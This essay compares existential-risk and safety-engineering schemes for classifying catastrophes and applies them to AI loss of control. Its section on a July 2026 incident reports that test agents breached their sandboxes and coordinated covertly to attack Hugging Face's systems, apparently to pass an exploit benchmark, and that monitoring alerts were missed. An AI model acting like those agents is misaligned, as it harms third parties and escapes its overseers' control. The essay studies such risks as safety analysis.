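# What AI threat taxonomies can learn from existential-risk and safety-engineering classification schemes

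## What classification schemes do, and two AI cases to test them on

A threat taxonomy sorts the ways AI could cause serious harm into categories. Many of these harms start from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Two older fields have classified other dangers for their own purposes. Scholars of existential risk compare threats as different as asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war because each might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Safety engineers study how chemical plants, aircraft and cars injure people, and try to find the dangers in a design before it is built. People who work on AI have begun to borrow both fields' classification schemes. Whether a borrowed scheme helps depends on what its inventors wanted it to do and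 on whether a misaligned AI is enough like the dangers they had in mind.

### Loss, hazard, accident and risk

The two fields share many terms but don't always define them the same way. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system or affected by it regard as unacceptable, such as a death or the theft of private data. An accident is an event that ends in a loss. Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be.

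The fields use the word "hazard" differently. For a safety engineer, a hazard is a system state or condition that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way in its analysis of an imaginary AI company that lets AI agents (models that run with tools and act over many steps) write its code. One of the eight hazards it lists is that the company's safeguards do not match what the model can do. A company could remain in that state for months without losing anything.

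Existential-risk scholars often use "hazard" as disaster researchers do, to mean the thing that strikes, such as an asteroid, a virus or an eruption. Suppose a driver with worn tyres sets out on an icy morning. A disaster researcher would call the ice the hazard, the worn tyres a vulnerability, and being on the road at all exposure. An engineer at the car company would say the hazard is that the car is moving too fast to stop in the distance it has, and would treat the ice as only part of the bad surroundings. Each usage follows from what its users can change. The engineer can't control the weather but can design a car that keeps its distance.

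When applied to AI, the disaster researcher's usage treats the misaligned model as the hazard and society as what it affects. In the engineering usage, the hazard might be a model with wider access than its safeguards can handle, whether or not the model is misaligned. A developer can check for that hazard before anyone has established what the model is inclined to do, which gives the engineering usage a practical advantage.

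"Loss of control" is harder to place. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found one writer who counts it as a harm in itself, but the more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over a company's code and infrastructure as a loss. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in a system's control relations as well as in failed parts. In the theory behind it, any system that leaves its safe bounds has by definition escaped its controls, so loss of control is a cause of every kind of accident. The phrase can therefore mean an outcome, a state or a cause, and a taxonomy that lists it beside "cyberattack" without specifying which will put the same event in two categories. In the ordinary sense, loss of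 control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which makes it a hazard.

### Sorting, generating and rating

People use classification schemes to sort known scenarios, to generate new ones, and to rate scenarios so they can decide which to deal with first. Each use has a different standard of success. A sorting scheme works well when every scenario fits a category and few fit more than one. A generating scheme works badly when its users miss hazards, but overlap between its categories does little harm, because finding the same hazard twice only wastes time. A rating scheme works badly when two competent people grade the same hazard differently, or when they agree on a grade that directs effort to the wrong place.

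All of this already happens in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026 by an international group of experts, lists taxonomies as a way to organise risks, threat modelling as a way to identify threats and vulnerabilities, and risk matrices as a way to rank risks by likelihood and impact. These uses overlap. The report notes that a taxonomy can also be a starting point for identifying risks, and it lists STPA under risk analysis, although engineers also use it to find hazards. It adds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited.

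The five older schemes fall out like this:

| Scheme | Field | Main job | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Existential-risk studies | Sorting | A place for each scenario according to how it ends, for example in extinction |
| What breaks and why nobody stopped it | Existential-risk studies | Sorting | A profile of each scenario: the critical system it hits, how the harm spreads, how prevention and mitigation fail |
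| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Chemical engineering | Generating | Possible deviations from the design, from guidewords such as "no", "more" and "other than" |
| Unsafe control actions, the central step of STPA | Systems safety | Generating | Commands that lead to a hazard when someone gives, withholds or mistimes them, or holds them for the wrong length of time |
| Severity, exposure and controllability, from the standard ISO 26262 | Car industry | Rating | An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D |

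An outcome scheme can place a scenario under extinction, but someone has to supply the scenario first. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin and colleagues, 2018), which classifies risks by what breaks, partly avoids this limit because its categories convert easily into questions. Barrett and colleagues apply those questions to AI: which critical systems would a loss of control affect, how would the effects spread, and how might prevention and mitigation fail? Assigning an ASIL grade, by contrast, requires a finished list of hazards. Missing a danger is therefore a serious criticism of HAZOP, which is used to find hazards, but is irrelevant to an ASIL.

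### What AI taxonomies divide by

Taxonomies of AI loss of control mostly use other distinctions. Barrett and colleagues collected the common ones from the literature. One is between active loss of control, in which the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. Another is between a quick, overt takeover, which some writers call "decisive", and an accumulation of small harms and weaknesses that reaches a trigger point after years.

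The division between intended and unintended loss of control is less clear, because it mixes the intentions of two parties. A person may deliberately help an AI system escape its constraints, the system may act on its own to take control, or control may be lost without either intending it. A taxonomy with a single "intentional" category groups the first two cases together, although their remedies have little in common.

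These distinctions are independent in principle, but in practice active scenarios tend to be sudden and passive ones gradual. This is not always so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which grades loss of control by level, describes it emerging gradually while models exert influence across social and economic life, which is slow but not obviously passive.

The other common approach is to grade by degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a proxy for both. They drew three degrees from the plot. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult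 but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact, and economic impact is a crude measure of persistence.

Policymakers have their own definitions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that providers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Its definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists possible origins, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification. The core of the definition therefore describes a state, which need not be permanent, and the list adds possible causes.

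The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly. Its 2025 edition reserved the term for cases where nobody controls one or several general-purpose AI systems any longer, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues identify that last phrase as a main difference from the EU Code. The 2026 edition appears to have changed the definition slightly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as describing systems beyond anyone's control where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. Carlucci and colleagues cite the same edition as an example of the view that loss of control is permanent and irrecoverable. If the ASIS summary is faithful, that reading is somewhat too strong, because the definition includes cases where control can be regained at great expense. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report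 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the ability to evade oversight and to carry out long-term plans among the report's conditions for such scenarios. These conditions belong to the active kind of loss of control.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the agents in sandboxes, environments isolated from its own infrastructure and the public internet, and had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true capabilities.

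Some of the tasks may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's plainer account of the episode, reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves, 93% came from those 198. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, also ran in the tests with reduced safeguards.

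The participation figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

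The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a computing cluster. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

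Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sift security signals. Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI system was behind it, but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On July 20, a week after the break-in had ended, the two companies matched the stolen credentials and realised that they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

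OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. Agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May 12, and late that month an internal team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity caused a service to fail. OpenAI repaired it, closed several weaknesses, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, but the leaders of that response did not grasp that the agents were communicating. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

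The evidence is unusually good for an AI incident, though uneven. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, accepted free use of its models but no payment, and worked from the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because there was so much material, the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the published text, but METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except in cases it marks. METR's work gives some independent support to the account of who took part. Its remit did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the account of the damage depends on the two companies.

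The engineering terms fit these facts. The losses were stolen data and credentials, and the accident was the intrusion of July 11 to 13. A hazard existed once agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards had a route to the internet, at least three days before Hugging Face lost anything. The case also meets the definition of misalignment, since OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

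Whether the July incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. It was not one under the 2025 Safety Report's wording, because OpenAI stopped the evaluations once it traced the alert to them, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model. The EU Code is harder to apply. Staff could have shut the agents down on any day in July, but for most of that time they did not know there was anything to shut down, and they were certainly not directing the agents reliably. Carlucci and colleagues ask whether people can constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm, and there is a strong case that the incident was a loss of control by that test. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, would count any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators",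 and the July agents plainly did. The incident is probably a deviation on Stix and colleagues' own scale.

### Gradual disempowerment

The other case has not happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence over its own affairs without any AI system seizing it. The paper starts from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to keep their citizens reasonably content. Culture has also needed people, so far, to make it and pass it on.

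Suppose AI does more and more of this work, better or more cheaply than people do. A firm replaces its accountants, then the managers who supervised them, because its competitors are doing the same. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the state comes to draw its revenue from companies that run largely on AI. Strikes lose their force because nobody needs the strikers' labor. Officials hand more decisions to AI systems that are faster and make fewer mistakes, and after some years few people are left who could take those decisions back. AI systems write much of what people read and serve as companions to many of them.

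Each change makes the others easier. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for rules that favour more of it, and people are less likely to see any of this as a problem when AI has produced most of their culture. Firms and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't. In the end, people may still vote, own things and give instructions, but doing so no longer changes much. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss could become effectively irreversible, and they count that as an existential catastrophe even though it requires no war or takeover.

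This scenario rests entirely on argument, with no incident log to check it against, and forecasters may reasonably doubt that voters and governments would let it run so far. It is a very different test case from the July incident, which was active and took days, because it is passive and takes years. It may not involve misalignment in the usual sense, since every AI system could be doing what its owner asked. It also fits awkwardly into the EU definition, which concerns the ability to shut down "a model", because people might keep that ability for each model separately and still be unable to do without all of them at once. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because of its uncertain nature, so this scenario has no place on the taxonomy's persistence axis.

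## Sorting catastrophes by how they end

The argument for sorting catastrophes by outcome starts from a view about why the worst ones are so bad. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would see it the other way around. His reason was that only the second war would cut off the rest of human history, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

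The philosopher Nick Bostrom roughly estimated that loss in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lives about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-8). The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up, which some philosophers dispute.

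On this view, the most important feature of a catastrophe is what it permanently destroys. If an asteroid or an engineered virus killed everyone, the same future would be lost. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might destroy nearly as much of that future while leaving most people alive. Sorting by ending is also useful because it requires people to justify claims that a loss would be permanent. For example, survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild civilisation eventually, so anyone who claims a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't.

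### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom published an earlier version of his scheme eleven years before, in *Existential Risks* (2002). That paper begins with a grid that compares risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their lives, as a life sentence in prison would.

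The grid therefore has six cells. At the personal scale, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local scale, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. At the global scale, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and the terminal cell holds the existential risks, which Bostrom divided into four classes. Three of the four definitions use the word "posthumanity", his term for a society of beings who have gained far greater abilities and much longer lives through technology.

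- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or through a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, human life goes on in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces.

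AI appears in all four classes, though in one only in a footnote. One of the bangs is a superintelligence whose makers give it the wrong goals. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He tentatively ranked such a superintelligence fourth among the bangs by probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living.

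The shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and a small group that rules the world because it chose the goals of the first superintelligence. Another is an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, that improves itself until nobody can resist it. In one whimper, machine minds copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Minds that spend resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" lose out to those that don't, and the winners may not be conscious.

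A footnote to the crunches describes a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. The footnote uses the word "whimper", apparently by mistake. Bostrom doubted that this case was a crunch, because a machine able to do this might itself count as a form of posthumanity, which would make the case a shriek.

Because the classes depend on speed as well as on the ending, they handle some slow scenarios badly. Bostrom classed alien conquest as a whimper partly because a civilisation spread across space would take a long time to conquer. But if humanity dwindled away over a thousand years without ever becoming posthuman, its extinction would fit no class. It would be too slow for a bang and too complete for a crunch, and shrieks and whimpers both require a posthuman civilisation.

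### The 2013 revision and Ord's three classes

In 2013 Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The new classes follow from a few yes-or-no questions, so each scenario in principle belongs to exactly one class. If humanity never reaches maturity, it either dies out first (human extinction) or survives without getting there (permanent stagnation). If it does reach maturity, the result is either "dismally and irremediably flawed" from the start (flawed realisation) or good at first and ruined later (subsequent ruination). Speed no longer affects the classification, so the slow dwindling counts as extinction.

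Permanent stagnation covers a collapse without recovery, a plateau, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom found it hard to believe that the cycle could continue for long periods, because its cause would have to bring down civilisation every time without ever killing everyone. Flawed realisation has two forms. In the "unconsummated" form, humanity never puts its technology to good use. For example, machines that lack consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody to enjoy the wealth. In the "ephemeral" form, things go well at first but cannot last, for example because competition between machine intelligences gradually destroys what was good.

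The revision left one problem unsolved. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent life, so that people who changed their own biology would not count as extinct. But this definition gives no clear reason to exclude a superintelligence built on Earth. If such a machine kills everyone and goes on to master nature, then on a literal reading humanity has reached technological maturity, and the case is a flawed realisation. The 2002 category "bang" has the same problem, since Bostrom defined it as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life but included an example in which a machine survives.

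Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) reduced the classes to three according to what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Fitch, Ord gave as examples a ruined environment in which people remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

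Ord's version is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether humanity has reached technological maturity. Ord classes both a regime that freezes technology next year and one that seizes power after technological maturity as dystopias, while Bostrom classes the first as stagnation and the second as flawed realisation. However, a comfortable world that stops advancing doesn't clearly fit any of Ord's three categories. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe, though many people who would be content to live there might find that odd.

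The table below classifies four AI scenarios under the three schemes. The 2002 classifications, including the doubt about the crunch, are Bostrom's, as is the 2013 classification of competing machine minds. The rest follow from the definitions.

| AI scenario | 2002 class | 2013 class | 2020 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with a mistaken goal kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction, or flawed realisation if the machine counts as "humanity" | Extinction |
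| A few people rule the world through the first superintelligence | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A superintelligence of limited ability holds humanity back for ever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Competing machine minds crowd out everything of value | Whimper | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia, or extinction if no people are left |

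### Outcome and stage in AI taxonomies

Researchers who work on the worst AI risks often define their field by outcome. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. This definition establishes which risks the field covers but does not sort them into types.

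*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation, leaving out wider losses of humanity's potential. It sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the disaster. The stages of AI power are narrow AI; "young" AI, which is somewhat more able than most people and is beginning to improve itself; and "mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth. For example, a wrong command to a robot army is a human error at the narrow stage, while a cold war between two AI systems is an interaction between agents at the mature stage.

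Because power should grow with time, an AI's stage gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the responsible agent shows whom a preventive measure should target. But the order of the stages comes from a forecast. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that an AI would already be improving itself when it turned against its makers and escaped into the internet, and their examples of AI that is not aligned with human values begin only at that rebellion. The agents in the July 2026 incident escaped their test environment at a much earlier stage, apparently to pass a test. A taxonomy organised by stages needs revising whenever events happen in a different order.

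The newer scale by Stix and colleagues also sorts by outcome. It includes failures far less severe than the end of civilisation, so an analyst can apply it to incidents that have happened.

### Whose values decide the class

The book *Calamity Theory* criticizes existential-risk studies, and its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Violence and suffering on a planetary scale fall into a lesser category if humanity survives them. Bostrom had anticipated part of this complaint, writing that an endurable risk need not be acceptable and that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for persecuted groups. The chapter also equates existential risk with extinction, although Bostrom's grid includes permanent ruin that people survive. Still, the grid does rank catastrophes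 this way, and the ranking will persuade only readers who give great weight to the distant future.

Even the claim that extinction would be bad is open to dispute. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that it follows naturally if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear on person-affecting views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, since those who never come to exist lose nothing. Philosophers who give strong priority to reducing suffering, or who think humans do more harm than good to other animals, may not regard extinction as bad. Greaves adds that they are still likely to see a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

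AI makes the disagreement sharper. Suppose an AI without consciousness replaces humanity and then creates huge numbers of other beings with good lives. Greaves, a philosopher who judges these outcomes without favoring any species, writes that this need not be an existential catastrophe. Someone with a special attachment to human beings would call it the worst thing that ever happened. They could agree on all the facts and still classify the scenario differently.

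Purely descriptive classes would avoid this, but Greaves notes that the only existing such definitions are about extinction, and they leave out too much. Bostrom admits that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require value judgements, but he argues that some of these are uncontroversial. Almost everyone would call it a dismal failure if a small population scraped a living from a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. He adds that people who are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, already have a reason to avoid it.

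These replies work well for the scenarios that most AI taxonomies cover, in which people lose control against their will and the result is acceptable under few moral views. They are weaker for scenarios in which machines inherit the world and flourish.

### Judging an outcome before it arrives

Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent while it might still be reversed. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, nobody living under the regime can be certain that one has occurred, because the regime might fall in twenty years.

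Greaves's preferred answer is to judge by expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the world before anyone takes C into account, E_C[V] is that value if C happened, and E_X[V] is that value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The difference in brackets is therefore what humanity's future is worth. The fraction α is a matter of choice, and Greaves suggests 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

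One of her examples is a dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of falling. For illustration, assume the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and that immediate extinction has a value of 0 and a permanent dictatorship a value of 2. If people overthrow the regime, the value returns to 100. The expected value after the takeover is therefore 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The loss of about 97 exceeds even the stricter threshold of 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. A definition based on the best future still possible would not count it as one, because the regime could still fall.

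Which events count as existential catastrophes depends on how we interpret "if C happened". Suppose the dictators have secretly made their rule permanent and the public later finds out. The discovery would lower any sensible estimate of how good the future will be, so under ordinary conditional probabilities it would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it changed nothing about the regime. Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event would bring about. Under this method, the takeover counts as the catastrophe and the discovery doesn't, because the discovery didn't cause the lock-in.

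This deals with the logical problem, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a one-in-a-hundred chance might take a thousand trials, and humanity cannot learn from even one trial of its own destruction. Estimates have to rest on argument and indirect evidence. Analysts can therefore use outcome classes to set priorities in advance, but the classes are a poor basis for monitoring, because an engineer who knows only that the danger is an unrecoverable dystopia doesn't know what to look for in an AI system.

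### One cause in several classes

The 2002 scheme puts the same mistake, developers giving a superintelligence the wrong goal, under both bangs and shrieks. It is a bang if the machine kills everyone and a shriek if the machine goes on to run a world that falls far short of what was possible. Someone trying to prevent the mistake has to look under both classes and would want the two cases listed together.

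A defender of outcome classes can answer that the scattering is informative, because a measure against one ending may bring about another. In Bostrom's example, governments might watch the entire population to prevent the use of an easily made technology that could destroy civilisation, and without safeguards that surveillance could support a permanent tyranny. Analysts who had classified the problem as "dangerous technology" might well record the surveillance as the solution and overlook the risk of tyranny.

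That is a good reason to keep outcome classes, but they do not help anyone decide where to intervene. Ord in effect concedes this by adding "risk factors", which cut across the separate threats and make several of them more likely. He estimated that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, and he named mass unemployment caused by AI as another factor. Turchin and Denkenberger met the same need by making the responsible agent one of their axes. A taxonomy for preventing AI catastrophes needs a second dimension of this kind, but one that only ranks them by importance does not.

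### Placing the two AI cases

The July 2026 incident belongs in the local and endurable cell of the 2002 grid, alongside a national recession, and in none of the existential classes. This placement fairly reflects the damage, since the companies could replace the credentials and repair their systems, and it is a useful corrective for anyone who saw the break-in as the start of an existential catastrophe. But the same theft by a human would belong in the same cell, because the placement doesn't depend on the hundreds of agents working together or the warnings that OpenAI missed. To judge how much worse the episode could have been, an analyst would have to imagine an attack on a different target and classify that instead.

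Gradual disempowerment goes at the top of the grid because the loss is global and perhaps permanent. If people survive, it is an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's terms and probably a flawed realisation in Bostrom's 2013 scheme, because an economy run by AI could well reach technological maturity. Classifying by outcome works better here than it did for the July incident. It groups a loss that involves no attack or accident with a violent takeover in which people lose as much, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss belongs there. But this placement depends on values. If the AI systems that ended up in charge were conscious and lived well, some philosophers would deny that a catastrophe had happened.

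The slow version also has no specific date. Greaves's formula applies to an event, and no single automated job or delegated decision would pass the threshold. She considers an alternative that suits this case better, which compares the expected value of the future at two times, using the objective chances at each. By that measure, an existential catastrophe could take place between 2030 and 2060, for example, without occurring on any particular day. Applying the measure would require working out the chances in both years.

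## Sorting catastrophes by what breaks, how harm spreads and why it was not stopped

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by what had to go wrong rather than by how they end. In this scheme, a catastrophe happens only when a critical system fails, a mechanism spreads the harm around the world, and people fail to prevent or mitigate it. The paper covers global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of severe harm on a world scale whether or not humanity could recover, so an analyst can use the scheme without first deciding whether a loss would be permanent.

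Their own example is a large asteroid. Its impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food system. People fail to stop the asteroid because they lack the technology to deflect it. Breaking the disaster down this way shows more than one place to intervene. Nobody can do much about the dust, but a society might learn to deflect asteroids or to produce food without sunlight.

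### The categories on each dimension

| Dimension | Groups of categories | The asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system affected | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | The food system |
| Global spread mechanism | Natural global scale, anthropogenic networks, replicators | Dust in the atmosphere |
| Prevention and mitigation failure | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | No means of deflection |

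A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The groups of critical systems form a hierarchy in which the higher systems depend on the lower ones. A person's organs depend on working cells, for example, and the food and health systems at the top depend on everything below them. Damage at the lower levels threatens survival directly. The higher systems keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, as with ocean acidity, which is linked to the carbon, sulphur and water cycles.

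Spread is a separate dimension because most failures stay local. A failed harvest in one region is a disaster, but it becomes a global catastrophe only if something carries the harm further. Air and water can do this, as can human-built networks such as airlines and the internet. So can replicators, which copy themselves as they spread and may be biological (a virus), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology or a shared video). These mechanisms are most dangerous in combination, as when a virus travels by plane.

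The categories of failed prevention range from one person's short-term thinking to conflicts between states. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 illustrates the institutional level, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it. The asteroid example is vaguer, because "we lacked the technology" could mean that voters never cared, a space agency had no budget, or governments could not agree on who should pay, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

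### What a grid can do that a list cannot

Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would be separate entries on an ordinary list, each for different experts, but they share cells on the grid because all three could darken the sky and starve people. This supports research into foods that don't depend on sunlight, which would help in all three disasters and which an astronomer or an arms-control negotiator might never think to propose. A measure that appears in many cells isn't automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter.

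*No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, gives some support to the idea that different kinds of disaster share factors. Isolation, self-sufficiency (above all in food), good government and decentralisation recurred as strengths across dangers as different as pandemics, nuclear war and large cyberattacks. But many of these factors conflict with each other, and no place was resilient to everything. Even Australia, which did well in the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation.

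A grid also prompts people to consider types of catastrophe that nobody has studied. The seven groups of systems, three groups of spread mechanisms and four levels of failure make 14 labels, which combine into 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 types of catastrophe, more than most people would list without a grid. For each empty cell, researchers can ask whether the system could fail in that way and whether anyone has checked.

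The cell may be empty for a good reason. The dimensions are separate but not fully independent. A computer worm, for example, has no obvious direct route to the sulphur cycle. An empty cell can mean that a combination is impossible or that nobody has imagined it yet, and with only eight scenarios on the grid, many cells were bound to be empty. Avin and colleagues claim only that exploring these combinations would improve understanding, and they don't guarantee that it would prevent surprises.

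A more serious weakness is that the published grid includes only two of the three dimensions. Avin and colleagues left out failures of prevention because including them split each scenario into many smaller ones. But a pandemic that follows from underfunded veterinary surveillance and one that starts with a laboratory leak can affect the same organs and spread on the same flights. They then differ only in why nobody stopped them, which is what a government would most want to know.

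Work on AI has adopted the idea of classifying risks along separate dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines these dimensions with models of the steps by which a risk leads to harm. The dimensions help identify safety measures that apply to many risks, while the step-by-step models help identify measures for a specific risk. Using both makes sense because classifying a risk by its dimensions doesn't show the order in which events happen.

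### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, wanted classes that would affect policy, so they did not classify by life-support system. They note that natural and engineered pandemics may call for different policies even if both attack the same systems and spread in the same way. Conversely, restricting access to dangerous information could hinder many malicious groups, whichever of Avin's 45 critical systems each meant to attack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still regard their scheme and Avin's as complementary.

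Their own scheme follows a disaster through three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. The scheme gives each risk one class per layer, based on how the risk gets past that layer.

| Layer | How a risk gets through | Classes |
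|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Its origin | Natural; unseen, accident or malicious (few people involved); latent, commons or conflict (many people involved) |
| Response | How it grows | Large from the start; by leverage, in a few big steps; by cascading, in many moderate ones |
| Resilience | How it finishes humanity | Directly: ubiquity, vector or agency. Indirectly: loss of habitat or capability |

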